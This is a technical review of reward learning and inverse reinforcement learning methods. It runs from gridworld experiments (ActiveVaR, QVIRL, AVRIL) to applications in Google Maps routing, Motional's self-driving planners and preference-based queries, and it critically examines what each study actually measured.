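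In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the learner ask the designer which of several possible reward functions works best in the training environment. The learner chooses the set of functions with the highest expected information gain. The answers show preferences between imperfect behaviours, which a demonstration of the best behaviour would not reveal. In their tests, this method did substantially better in new environments than learning from a single written reward. But if lava is a separate feature and the training grid contains none, comparing reward functions there cannot reveal lava's value.

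Both methods rely on the learner recognising lava as something new. A robot that perceives lava as an odd shade of dirt would give lava the reward for dirt and have no uncertainty to make it cautious.

Even when a feature is on the list, the learner can misjudge its importance if the teacher neglects it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee who keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it gets to people. A learner that assumes the person attends equally to every feature may conclude that distance to people hardly matters. An information-gain rule is then unlikely to select questions about that distance, because the posterior has almost no uncertainty about it.

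Merker and colleagues' method uses an earlier technique to detect which features the demonstrations taught poorly. It then corrects the prior by keeping what the learner inferred about the well-taught features, discarding what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assuming that features judged irrelevant have weights near zero. Questions chosen by information gain are then mostly about the neglected features, and the robot tells the person to concentrate on them. In simulations with few questions, correcting the prior improved results by up to 30.8% over standard active learning. In a user study, the corrected prior and the robot's explanations each improved the inferred reward, and using both improved it more.

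A standard Boltzmann-rational expert never forgets a feature. Merker and colleagues' simulated expert is more realistic because it has a separate β for each feature, which would be easy to add to a terrain grid.

### How people answer

Most methods that learn from comparisons assume that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward, but this may be wrong. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examined 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a delivery task on a 10×10 grid. These preferences were closer to a model in which people judge each clip by its regret, meaning how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones.

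The total-reward and regret models can make very different predictions. Suppose each move gives a reward of −1, a coin gives 1 and reaching the goal gives 50. In one three-move clip, a vehicle drives directly away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a total reward of −2. In the other, it drives three cells towards the goal, for a total of −3. The total-reward model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. The first clip has a regret of 5 and the second has a regret of 0, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the second more than 99% of the time. A learner that assumed the wrong model could infer that these people cared little about reaching the goal.

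In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried changing how people answer instead of changing the preference model. Showing people the total reward or regret of each clip brought their answers close to the chosen model, but this requires already knowing the reward, so it only shows what is possible. Training people to follow a model also worked well, but when they applied the training to a new task, one of the models no longer fitted their answers at all, possibly because the work was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had smaller and less consistent effects.

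Some recent results are more reassuring. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the behaviour of a simulated agent, and policies learned from their ratings were only slightly worse than those learned from simulated ratings. *CRED* (2026) tested a method that designs environments as well as questions. With 25 participants on a tabletop task, the median correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.97, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods.

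The CRED study's instructions told participants what to want, so the study had a true reward to compare against. This keeps one of the main advantages of a grid while adding real human answers. But the study tests whether people can express a preference they have just learned, which may be easier than working out their own preferences about, say, how closely to follow another car.

### Questions that a person can't answer

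On a grid, the learner can place the expert in any cell. Nobody can safely put a driver into a skid at 100 km/h to see what they would do next, and a still picture would omit the speed and the feel of the wheel. A simulator partly solves this problem if people drive in it as they would on a road.

People may also lack the skill to demonstrate what the learner asks for. In *InterPReT* (2026), 34 people taught a simulated car to drive around a track. Some couldn't reliably finish a lap, so they demonstrated separate sections. If a learner had asked them for complete laps, many of their demonstrations would have ended in crashes, which would count as evidence about their preferences under the Boltzmann formula.

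Query rules select situations in which the answer is uncertain, and people may find these the hardest. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) cites research showing that difficult questions frustrate people and that people want to express uncertainty. It recommends choosing questions that are both informative and easy to answer.

Expected information gain accounts for unreliable answers only if the learner knows how unreliable they are. At the two-way junction, the first answer is worth 0.47 bits if the expert has β = 2. If the question is so confusing that the expert guesses half the time, the answer is worth only 0.11 bits. A learner that doesn't know about the guessing would raise its belief to 0.88 after one answer, instead of the correct 0.69. Researchers can test this on a grid by making the simulated expert less reliable in unfamiliar or evenly balanced situations.

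Explaining what the robot needs may help, but *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that simulations can't show whether real users can turn an explanation into a useful demonstration. Its user study therefore used a real robot arm.

Another approach lets the person decide when to give information. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five licensed drivers watched a simulated car's predicted path and took over when it looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. Each driver had been following the situation, so nobody had to judge an isolated snapshot. But the learner receives information only about situations that its current policy gets into.

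### Other drivers and the cost of mistakes

Adding another moving agent to an 8×8 grid raises the number of states from 64 to 4,096, and adding two raises it to 262,144. A computer can solve both exactly, so grid experiments can include other agents. Predicting how those agents will react is harder. If a learner leaves larger gaps than the human drivers it learned from, other drivers may cut in more often, and the demonstrations may show little about how to respond. A learner that treats traffic as a fixed part of the dynamics would not expect this change. A grid experiment could test this by including a second agent that responds to the first, then changing how it responds after the learner has finished asking questions.

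In a grid simulation, walking into lava only lowers the agent's score, and the next episode starts with an undamaged agent. This makes exploration look less harmful than it would be with a real car or robot. AceIRL deliberately sends the agent to the states it has the least information about, which on a road or in a kitchen may be where it can do the most harm. A fair comparison would count the reward lost while learning as well as the regret of the final policy.

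Measuring rare failures also takes much larger tests than most grid studies run. To be 95% confident that a system makes a serious mistake in fewer than one trip in a million, a researcher would need about three million trips with no such mistake. A fast grid simulation can run that many episodes, but the result would apply only to the situations its designer included.

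## What happened when methods tested on grids were run on larger tasks?

Researchers who take a reward learner beyond a grid usually lose some of the measurements that made the grid useful, but they need not lose many at the first step. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popović and Koltun moved from a grid to a simulated highway with human demonstrations and scored their method the same way on both.

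### Objectworld and the police rule

The *Objectworld* grid contains randomly placed objects, each with an inner and an outer colour. The learner knows how far each cell is from the nearest object of each colour, but only two of the outer colours, say red and blue, affect the reward. The reward is positive in cells that are both within three cells of a red object and within two of a blue one, negative in cells that meet only the red condition, and zero everywhere else.

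Most methods at the time modelled the reward as a weighted sum of features, which can't represent this pattern. Suppose a cell earns +1 near both red and blue, −1 near red alone and 0 near blue alone. If one feature marks cells near red and another marks cells near blue, the red feature's weight must be −1 and the blue feature's must be 0. The weighted sum near both is then −1 instead of +1.

Levine and colleagues instead used a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. A formula called a kernel defines how similar two cells *x* and *x*′ are:

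$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \lambda_k\,(x_k - x'_k)^2\Big)$$

Here *x*ₖ is the value of feature *k*, σ² sets how much rewards vary overall, and λₖ is the weight on that feature. If λₖ is close to zero, two cells can differ greatly in that feature and still have the same reward. The learner looks for the rewards and weights that best explain the demonstrations without making the function needlessly complicated. It can then use the distances in a new grid to predict the rewards there.

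The method was tested on 32×32 grids with between 4 and 128 demonstrations of eight steps each. With 16 or more demonstrations, the learned rewards consistently led to policies as good as those planned with the true reward. The rewards also worked well in four new layouts with the objects in different places. Maximum entropy IRL with a weighted-sum reward improved as it received more demonstrations but still performed worse. The method also worked with 12 colours, when only two of the 24 distances mattered.

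Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for methods that represent reward as a weighted sum of features, and they expect older methods to do about as well when good features are available. Their results show that the method can learn a kind of reward that others can't, but they don't measure how common such rewards are.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still uses Objectworld, in a 10×10 version with several experts with different goals. In the grid generated for that study, an expert meant to seek blue and avoid red in effect only avoided red, so its demonstrations couldn't test whether the learner would recover a preference for blue.

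The highway in the 2011 study has three lanes of cars and motorcycles, some of them police vehicles, all moving at a constant speed. The agent can change lanes and drive up to four times as fast as the traffic. It should drive as fast as possible, but no more than twice the speed of traffic when within two car-lengths of the police. This is another combination of features that a weighted sum represents badly.

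With simulated demonstrations and distances sorted into bins, the new method did modestly better than older ones on its training highways and much better on new highways. Testing only on the training highways would have missed most of its advantage.

Levine and colleagues then used human demonstrations. A video published with the paper shows a person driving according to the police rule. Because the researchers had written that rule down, they still had a true reward and could calculate regret. The method did about as well with human demonstrations as with simulated ones, which they took as a sign that their model of imperfect experts was reasonable. But the test avoided a central difficulty of learning from ordinary drivers, because nobody has written down what those drivers want.

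### ActiveVaR without a true reward

Brown and colleagues also moved from grids to a simulated three-lane highway, but without the score they had used on the grids. Their rule, ActiveVaR, selects queries about the state where the apprentice might lose the most reward. On 8×8 grids, they compared it with ARC, an earlier method that selects the trajectories for which a person's critique should give the most information about the reward.

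ARC learned more from each query, but it took an average of 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR. A person answering 20 of ARC's queries would wait almost five hours. Brown and colleagues describe the difference in speed as three orders of magnitude, but their timings give a factor of about 86,000, which is nearly five orders. ActiveVaR's largest reported advantage over random querying, the factor of 3.45, also came from a grid.

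In the driving simulator, the researchers demonstrated safe driving themselves, using a keyboard. They did not specify a true reward, so they couldn't calculate regret. They published only examples of the situations the learner selected. As the learner received more demonstrations, it began asking about rarer situations that the demonstrations hadn't covered. These are sensible questions, but a rule that simply looked for unfamiliar situations would also ask about them, even where mistakes would do little harm.

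For their third task, setting a table, they restored the true reward by returning to simulated experts. The reward for placing an item at position *x* is

$$R(x) = \sum_i w_i \exp\big(-\lVert x-c_i\rVert^2/\sigma_i^2\big).$$

Each term raises or lowers the reward around a point *cᵢ*, which is either an object on the table or one of nine fixed positions. The learner has to infer the weights *wᵢ*. It generates 50 random arrangements of the table and estimates how far its placement in each could be from the person's choice. It then queries the person about the arrangement where the 95th percentile of that distance is highest.

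Over 100 simulated trials, questions chosen by this rule led to smaller placement errors than random questions, both for putting a vase in the middle of the table and for putting a spoon in a bowl. The rewards and answers were synthetic, so the researchers didn't have to rearrange the table for every query. They then used a real robot to check whether the learned rewards produced sensible placements in several arrangements, and published a video but no error figures.

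In their abstract, Brown and colleagues write that their approach outperforms standard active IRL methods on grids, simulated driving and table setting. They compared it with such methods only on grids. For table setting they compared it only with random queries, and for driving they made no comparison.

### QVIRL on grids

ActiveVaR needs Q-values for many possible reward functions, which are slow to compute outside small problems. Bajgar and colleagues addressed this in August 2026 with *QVIRL*, which learns a distribution over Q-values directly. It has four parts:

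1. A neural network takes a state and an action and produces a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value. It also produces a short list of numbers, which determines how strongly this Q-value is correlated with others.
2. These outputs define a joint normal distribution over Q-values. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the expert's choices, so demonstrations reveal differences between Q-values better than their overall level.
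3. The formula that recovers rewards from Q-values turns this into a distribution over rewards.
4. Training makes the expert's actions likely while keeping the distribution over rewards close to the prior.

The training objective is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log p(a \mid s;\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\theta(r)\,\Vert\,p(r)\big),$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters, *q*_θ(*r*) is its distribution over rewards and *p*(*r*) is the prior.

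The third part uses the highest Q-value in the next state, but the maximum of several normally distributed numbers is not normally distributed. If the next state has two actions with independent Q-values, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the higher of the two has a mean of 0.56. A shortcut that always uses the action with the higher mean would estimate this mean as 0 and, with γ = 0.9, overestimate the current reward by 0.51. Bajgar and colleagues instead use a formula from 1961 that gives the correct mean and variance for two actions. The learner treats the result as normal and repeats the calculation for each remaining action.

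They tested QVIRL on 100 random 8×8 grids. The learner saw five demonstrations of at most five steps each, so at least 39 of the 64 cells had no demonstrated action. They used ValueWalk to get a near-exact posterior. Bajgar and three colleagues had introduced this slower sampling method in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). On a small grid with nine unknown rewards, ValueWalk's samples had not differed significantly from those of Ramachandran and Amir's original method.

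The other comparison was with AVRIL, a faster method from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021). AVRIL learns a distribution over rewards but only one estimate of each Q-value.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% range | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% range | 91% | 91% | 73% |
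| Average log-probability of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Apprentice's return (random = 0, optimal = 100) | 75 | 71 | −22 |

QVIRL's 90% coverage is weak evidence that it learned from the demonstrations. The rewards again came from the learner's own prior, so a learner that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also have had 90% coverage. Because the prior's standard deviation was 3, that learner's average log-probability would have been about −2.52, almost as good as ValueWalk's. Twenty-five steps give little information about most of the cells. QVIRL's return of 71 is better evidence that it learned something useful.

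AVRIL did much worse than the prior on log-probability, and its apprentice did worse than random behaviour, even though Bajgar and colleagues had adapted AVRIL to use the known dynamics and had chosen its most sensitive setting using 10 additional grids.

QVIRL also showed a weakness when compared with the reference posterior from ValueWalk. Bajgar and colleagues tried a cautious QVIRL apprentice that maximises its average return under the worst 10% of reward functions. Caution raised that worst-case return, measured under ValueWalk's posterior, only from 49.0 to 49.7, but the return under the true reward fell from 70.8 to 66.9. ValueWalk's own cautious policy had a worst-case return of 62.1. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL approximates the extremes of the posterior less well than its average. This could affect ActiveVaR, which depends on those extremes.

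### QVIRL in simulators and games

Bajgar and colleagues then tested QVIRL and other methods on Lunar Lander, where eight numbers describe the spacecraft's state, and Highway, where the learner receives the positions and speeds of five vehicles. The experts were neural networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the learner was given the β with which they chose their actions. QVIRL reached expert-level returns with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods caught up once they had 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three in Highway.

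In two Atari games, the learner had to work from images. Each observation consists of four greyscale frames of 84×84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Each method received 20 demonstrations. The table also includes IQ-Learn, which estimates Q-values without a posterior, and behavioural cloning:

| Method | Pong score | Pong log-probability | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
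| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

The log-probabilities measure how well each method predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations. QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn and predicted actions much better. AVRIL did badly at Pong, but its Space Invaders score was close enough to QVIRL's that the difference could easily be chance. The Space Invaders scores alone would give little reason to suspect that AVRIL's posterior was poor.

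QVIRL's predictions were still not good in absolute terms. The log-probabilities appear to be averages per action. If so, guessing uniformly among the six actions in each game would give −1.79, better than any method in the table. QVIRL may therefore have been overconfident on Atari, though it was well calibrated on the grids.

The version of QVIRL used on the grids also differed from the one used on the larger tasks. On the grids, Bayes' theorem determined how much weight the prior got, and the learner averaged over all possible next states. In the larger tasks, the researchers had to choose the prior's weight, and the learner used one observed next state in place of each average. That substitution is exact only if the next state is certain. For Atari, they also designed the prior by hand, giving most of its weight in Pong to small image patches and motion. The grid results support the basic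 approximation, but they don't test these changes.

Active querying was not scaled up as far as learning from fixed demonstrations. On the grids, all three Bayesian methods used Reward-EIG, the rule from Bajgar and colleagues' 2025 paper, to ask for up to 30 demonstrations. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after 10 queries. AVRIL doesn't provide the distribution over Q-values that the rule needs, so using the rule with AVRIL required sampling rewards and solving a planning problem for each one.

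In Lunar Lander, the learner began with one demonstration, then chose where the expert should start each additional 10-step segment. Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR both did substantially better than random choice. ActiveVaR already had results on grids and simulated tables, and this added a scored success in a continuous environment.

However, the experiment included no other query rules, so it doesn't show whether any ranking from the grids still holds. The learner also chose from 100 states sampled from expert data, so it couldn't query the expert about how to recover from a spin if the expert had never been in one.

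Bajgar and colleagues also built a version of Highway for active querying but reported no results for it, and they did not test active querying on Atari. Computing time would have been a serious obstacle on Atari. Training on Space Invaders took about seven hours, so a single run that retrained from scratch after each of 30 answers would take almost nine days.

### Which measurements disappear?

The table shows what the researchers measured as they moved to larger or more realistic tasks:

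| Method and task | Performance | Check on uncertainty | Query rule compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveVaR, grids | Regret | None reported | Policy entropy, ARC, random |
| ActiveVaR, driving | None | None | Nothing |
| ActiveVaR, simulated table | Placement error | Risk bound against actual worst error | Random |
| ActiveVaR, real robot | Video only | None | Not tested |
| QVIRL, grids | Return | Coverage and near-exact posterior | Same rule with AVRIL or ValueWalk |
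| QVIRL, Lunar Lander | Return | Prediction of expert actions | Random |
| QVIRL, Highway and Atari | Return | Prediction of expert actions | Not tested |

The true reward is unavailable when the experimenter no longer defines the task, which can happen even on a grid. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a new kind of reward function on Objectworld. The learner infers an ideal combination of features, and each state's reward depends on its distance from that ideal in a curved space. They measured regret on 32×32 grids and in four new layouts, where their method did best.

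Rusu and colleagues then applied the method to people walking around a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. They divided the floor into 30-centimetre cells and used the same five actions as in Objectworld, so the gallery was effectively another gridworld. But nobody knew the visitors' true rewards, so they couldn't calculate regret. Instead, they simulated 10 visits for each of four recorded paths held out of training, and measured how far the simulated visitors were from the real ones.

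The method had the smallest error and used 15 reward parameters, compared with 1,601 for a neural network. This is evidence that it can predict paths in the existing gallery, though from only four test paths. It doesn't show whether the learned reward would predict where people would go if the museum moved the exhibits, which is the kind of transfer tested on Objectworld.

By contrast, *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) could still report regret beyond a grid because it used simulators. Its tasks were a four-room 19×19 grid, a highway and a recommender system. The method infers the rewards of many agents at once by treating each agent's behaviour as a different mixture of a few shared patterns. It needs one computationally intensive calculation per pattern instead of one per agent, and doubling the number of agents increased computing time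 by about 16%.

Tran and colleagues also changed the environment and compared the new behaviour with the best behaviour under the same rewards, as one can in a grid but not in a museum.

Experiments on larger tasks lack a near-exact posterior because computing one takes too much computation. ValueWalk can sample thousands of reward functions on an 8×8 grid, but it scales poorly to larger problems. Larger experiments may also leave out competing query rules for the same reason. ARC was already too slow to question a person interactively on a 64-cell grid, so its absence from a larger experiment would be little evidence of how good its questions are.

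Measuring coverage also requires many true reward functions. Bajgar and colleagues drew new rewards for each of 100 grids, so they could count how often the truth fell inside QVIRL's ranges. Lunar Lander has one standard reward function. A researcher could check the ranges against it in many states, but testing whether the learner is calibrated across the rewards its prior allows would require many versions of the game with different rewards, and an expert trained for each.

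Some newer methods still start with small tasks. Villin and colleagues tested their rule for choosing environments on problems with at most 49 states and left larger ones to future work. For those, they suggest using a neural network to produce the features and applying their sensitivity calculation only to its last layer. This would make the calculation smaller, but their guarantees assume the features are known in advance.

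An engineer who only wants an apprentice to land a spacecraft may not need to check the learner's uncertainty, because the landing score measures success directly. But a query rule uses that uncertainty to decide what to ask, and a cautious planner uses it to decide what to avoid, so both can fail even when the ordinary apprentice performs well.

### Finding a fault in a method built for hospitals

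A grid can expose this kind of failure in a method designed for larger problems, such as AVRIL. Chan and van der Schaar wanted to infer doctors' preferences from records of intensive care, where a learner can't experiment on patients. They tested AVRIL on decisions about ventilators and antibiotics. It had the highest accuracy and precision of the methods they compared, but the records contain no true reward, so these scores measured only whether it chose the same treatments as the doctors.

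The AVRIL paper compared the learned reward with a known one in a single toy gridworld. Its maps showed that AVRIL was more uncertain about cells the expert had rarely visited, as it should be. However, the colours were scaled on each map, so the maps showed where uncertainty was higher but not whether the amount was right. The paper didn't report how often the true reward fell inside AVRIL's ranges.

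Bajgar and colleagues found the problem on a 3×3 grid with a goal worth 100 and an obstacle worth −30. In five of the nine cells, AVRIL's posterior had a standard deviation below 0.2, compared with 40 to 64 for the near-exact posterior. AVRIL's average rewards were also close to zero almost everywhere. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had already described a similar failure, in which the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle were extremely unlikely under AVRIL's posterior.

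The cause is AVRIL's single estimate of each Q-value. When the dynamics are known, a complete set of Q-values determines a single reward function. AVRIL links its distribution over rewards to that function, and a setting controls how strongly. In the 3×3 example, raising the setting from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to below 0.001 in eight cells, while lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the posterior to the prior. Bajgar and colleagues note that the original paper doesn't explain how to choose the setting.

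AVRIL's estimates on this grid still predicted actions consistent with the demonstrations, because small Q-values can still rank the actions correctly. A test that only compared actions would have missed the problem. The tested version used known dynamics, unlike the version for hospital records, so the 52% coverage doesn't carry over to the hospital version. But the hospital version also uses a single estimate of each Q-value, and that is a good reason to distrust its stated uncertainty about what the doctors wanted, even where it predicts their treatments well.

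## How is reward learning used on real roads and robots?

Navigation apps record far more of people's choices than hospitals do. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used 110 million recorded trips to infer what people want from a route. To their knowledge, theirs is the largest published study of inverse reinforcement learning in a real-world setting.

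### Route choice in Google Maps

A road network is like a huge, irregular gridworld. Each state is a stretch of road, each action is a turn onto the next stretch, and the trip ends at the destination. No stretch has a reward above zero, so the best route is the one with the smallest total penalty. The worldwide network has about 200 million states, three times as many as in the earlier car example, but planning on it is much easier because a given turn always leads to the same road and most junctions offer only a few turns. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds the best route exactly.

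The learner starts from hand-tuned penalties. It predicts which roads drivers would use under the current rewards, then raises the reward of roads they used more than predicted and lowers the reward of roads they used less. Google can then store one reward for each stretch of road and search for the best route for each request. This avoids storing a table of the best turn from every road to every destination, which would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ entries.

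The predictions depend on how the learner models drivers' mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational driver may choose badly at the next turn but follows the best route afterwards. Maximum entropy IRL spreads probability over all possible routes, which takes longer to compute. Barnes and colleagues' method, *RHIP* (Receding Horizon Inverse Planning), allows for mistakes over a set number of turns and then assumes the best route. Ten turns gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL.

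Maximum entropy IRL can also fail on a road network. Suppose every junction offers three turns and every stretch has a reward of −1. Each added stretch triples the number of possible routes but multiplies the weight of each by e⁻¹, or 0.37. Since 3 × 0.37 is more than 1, the total weight grows without limit, and the method predicts that drivers never arrive. Barnes and colleagues proved when this happens and avoided it by choosing settings carefully, and RHIP doesn't have the problem.

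They counted a route as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. The table shows the results for car trips in nine test cities, with RHIP as the learning method:

| How the route was chosen | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Shortest predicted travel time | 40.3% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 46.3% |
| Separate learned reward for each stretch of road | 49.3% |
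| Neural network plus separate rewards | 50.3% |

Worldwide, the best version raised exact matches from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the gain was about 24%, but that figure covers only the test cities because worldwide data was unavailable.

The choice of learning method made little difference. With the same reward model, maximum entropy IRL reached 50.1% in the test cities, compared with RHIP's 50.3%. Barnes and colleagues call RHIP's lead over the next-best method statistically significant, but the p-values were 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

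The separate rewards helped more, partly because they corrected mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. The learner gave that road a large positive correction, which improves routes but isn't evidence that drivers prefer roads with gates. If someone later locked the gate and the map didn't change, routes planned with this reward would still lead drivers there, much as the agent in the three-cell example pushed against the new wall.

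The drivers were using navigation on these trips. Some may have just followed the app's suggestion, so an exact match is not always evidence of what the driver preferred.

### Driving in Las Vegas

Choosing a route doesn't involve deciding how hard to brake when another car cuts in. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tackled that problem at the self-driving car company Motional. Their system, *DriveIRL*, avoids planning over all possible movements by choosing from a short list:

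1. A hand-written program generates 50 to 150 possible trajectories, from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
2. A safety filter imagines following each trajectory for one second and then braking firmly while the other vehicles brake hard. It rejects any trajectory that would bring the car within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead.
3. A neural network gives each remaining trajectory a reward, based on features such as time to collision, jerkiness and speed relative to the limit.
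4. The car starts to follow the trajectory with the highest reward, and the process repeats.

The network learned from about 556 hours of human driving. The researchers used maximum entropy IRL, which is easy to compute exactly here because the list of trajectories is short. The human's own trajectory is usually not on the list, so the learner treats the nearest safe candidate as the human's choice. When the researchers trained on the human's exact trajectory instead, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. Removing time to collision from the features raised the rate to 5.5%, so the system depended heavily on well-chosen features.

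Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles on the Las Vegas Strip. The human operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour and otherwise only where the rules required it. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles and the operator made only required takeovers. That distance is too short to establish reliability, because the true rate of other takeovers could still be as high as one every 2.3 miles, at 95% confidence. The researchers had also removed lane changes from the training data, so the drives mainly tested whether the car could follow a lane and keep a sensible distance.

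Motional's later system uses the learned reward more narrowly. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *TreeIRL* that most of DriveIRL's candidate trajectories accelerated or braked too much for the situation, and that sometimes every candidate was unsuitable. They replaced the hand-written generator with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates on the most promising. The search mostly handles safety and progress, while the learned reward is used to pick the most human-like of the resulting trajectories, a choice that mainly affects comfort.

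TreeIRL learned its reward from 1,360 hours of driving. In tests that included more than 500 miles of autonomous driving around Las Vegas, it had the best overall performance of the planners compared. This is much stronger evidence than DriveIRL's 15.7 autonomous miles, although TreeIRL also handled only lane following and keeping its distance.

### One reward and no questions

Google's and Motional's systems both keep the exponential model of human choice and a finite set of options, but drop the known true reward, the posterior and the active queries. Bajgar and colleagues cite Google Maps and DriveIRL as examples of how IRL applied at real-world scale generally produces a single estimate of the reward.

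A standard sampler couldn't feasibly estimate the full posterior over the 360 million parameters in the Google Maps model. Even under the more favourable formula for Ramachandran and Amir's method, in which the number of samples grows with the square of the number of parameters, it would need on the order of 10¹⁷ samples. Without a posterior, however, the learner can't distinguish a road where many trips support a correction of zero from one where the correction stayed at zero because nobody drove there.

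Questions would also add little on busy roads, where thousands of people already demonstrate their choices. They could be more useful for driving in traffic, because dangerous situations are rare in recorded data, but asking about those situations safely requires a simulator.

### Asking people to compare trajectories

People find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or move a robot arm with many joints. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) instead showed people two trajectories and asked which they preferred. They developed the method directly in a driving simulator with other moving vehicles, where it learned the reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions. They also tested it with real people.

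This line of work could start in a simulator because it avoids planning for every candidate reward. To interpret a comparison, the learner only has to add up the features of two finished trajectories. The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and the probability that a person prefers *A* to *B* is

$$P(A \mid w) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-w^\top(\Phi(A)-\Phi(B))\big)}.$$

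Here *w* is the list of weights the learner must infer, and Φ is the list of features for a trajectory. The learner needs to plan only when it turns the final weights into behaviour.

To see how one query works, suppose the person is either "hurried", with a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on distance from other cars, or "cautious", with the weights reversed. The learner assigns each type a probability of 0.5.

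1. It generates possible pairs of trajectories. In one pair, *A* is faster by 4 units and *B* leaves a gap that is larger by 4 units.
2. It predicts the answer under each set of weights. A hurried person would choose *A* with probability 0.92, and a cautious person with probability 0.08.
3. It scores every pair with a query rule and shows the person the pair with the highest score.
4. If the person chooses *A*, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "hurried" from 0.5 to 0.92, and the learner starts again.

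A real learner replaces the two types of person with many samples of *w*. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) used 1,000 samples in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*.

### A query rule that prefers pointless questions

Sadigh and colleagues' query rule was *volume removal*. It looks for a pair where either answer would eliminate as much of the distribution over weights as possible:

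$$\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(A\mid w)],\ \mathbb{E}_w[1-P(B\mid w)]\big\}$$

This sounds sensible, but the score depends only on the average prediction. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the learner considers both answers equally likely, whatever the reason:

| Pair | *P*(*A*) if hurried | *P*(*A*) if cautious | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast or large gap | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.59 bits |
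| Almost identical | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.5 | Under 0.001 bits |
| Identical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

*Asking Easy Questions* proved that a pair of identical trajectories always achieves the highest possible score. The same fault left action entropy stuck in the jail. When there are only two possible answers, the two rules rank questions in the same order, because both give higher scores to questions whose answer probabilities are closer to an even split.

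Volume removal had still worked fairly well in practice because the best pair was difficult to find. The search usually returned a pair that was good but not the best, and that pair happened to be more informative than the best one.

Expected information gain avoids the fault, as it did in the jail. In simulations of a car, two robots and a simple mathematical system, it led to faster learning than volume removal. Fifteen people then tried the car and one of the simulated robots, and 12 tried a real Fetch robot, a wheeled base with an arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen them. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from those questions.

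The same study derived a stopping rule. The learner subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and stops asking when every total is negative. This rule is optimal for the chosen penalty, but someone still has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits of information justify a minute of a person's time.

### Making the questions practical

A person also has to wait while the computer chooses each question. In Bıyık and Sadigh's driving simulator, choosing questions one at a time took 79.2 seconds per question, so 150 questions would mean more than three hours of waiting. Choosing them in batches of ten cut this to about 5.5 seconds per question, or about 14 minutes in total.

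The ten highest-scoring questions tend to be nearly the same. The most effective of their methods therefore starts with the best 200 and repeatedly discards the lower-scoring of the two most similar questions until ten remain. Within a batch, the learner can't use one answer to choose the next question, so it generally needs more questions overall.

Ten people answered 150 questions in this study, and about 70 were enough for safe and sensible steering at a fixed speed. Most people had similar preferences, but one preferred collisions to leaving the road. Another regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. A learner would treat this person's answers as a preference for risk, but they may have partly misjudged what the simulation showed.

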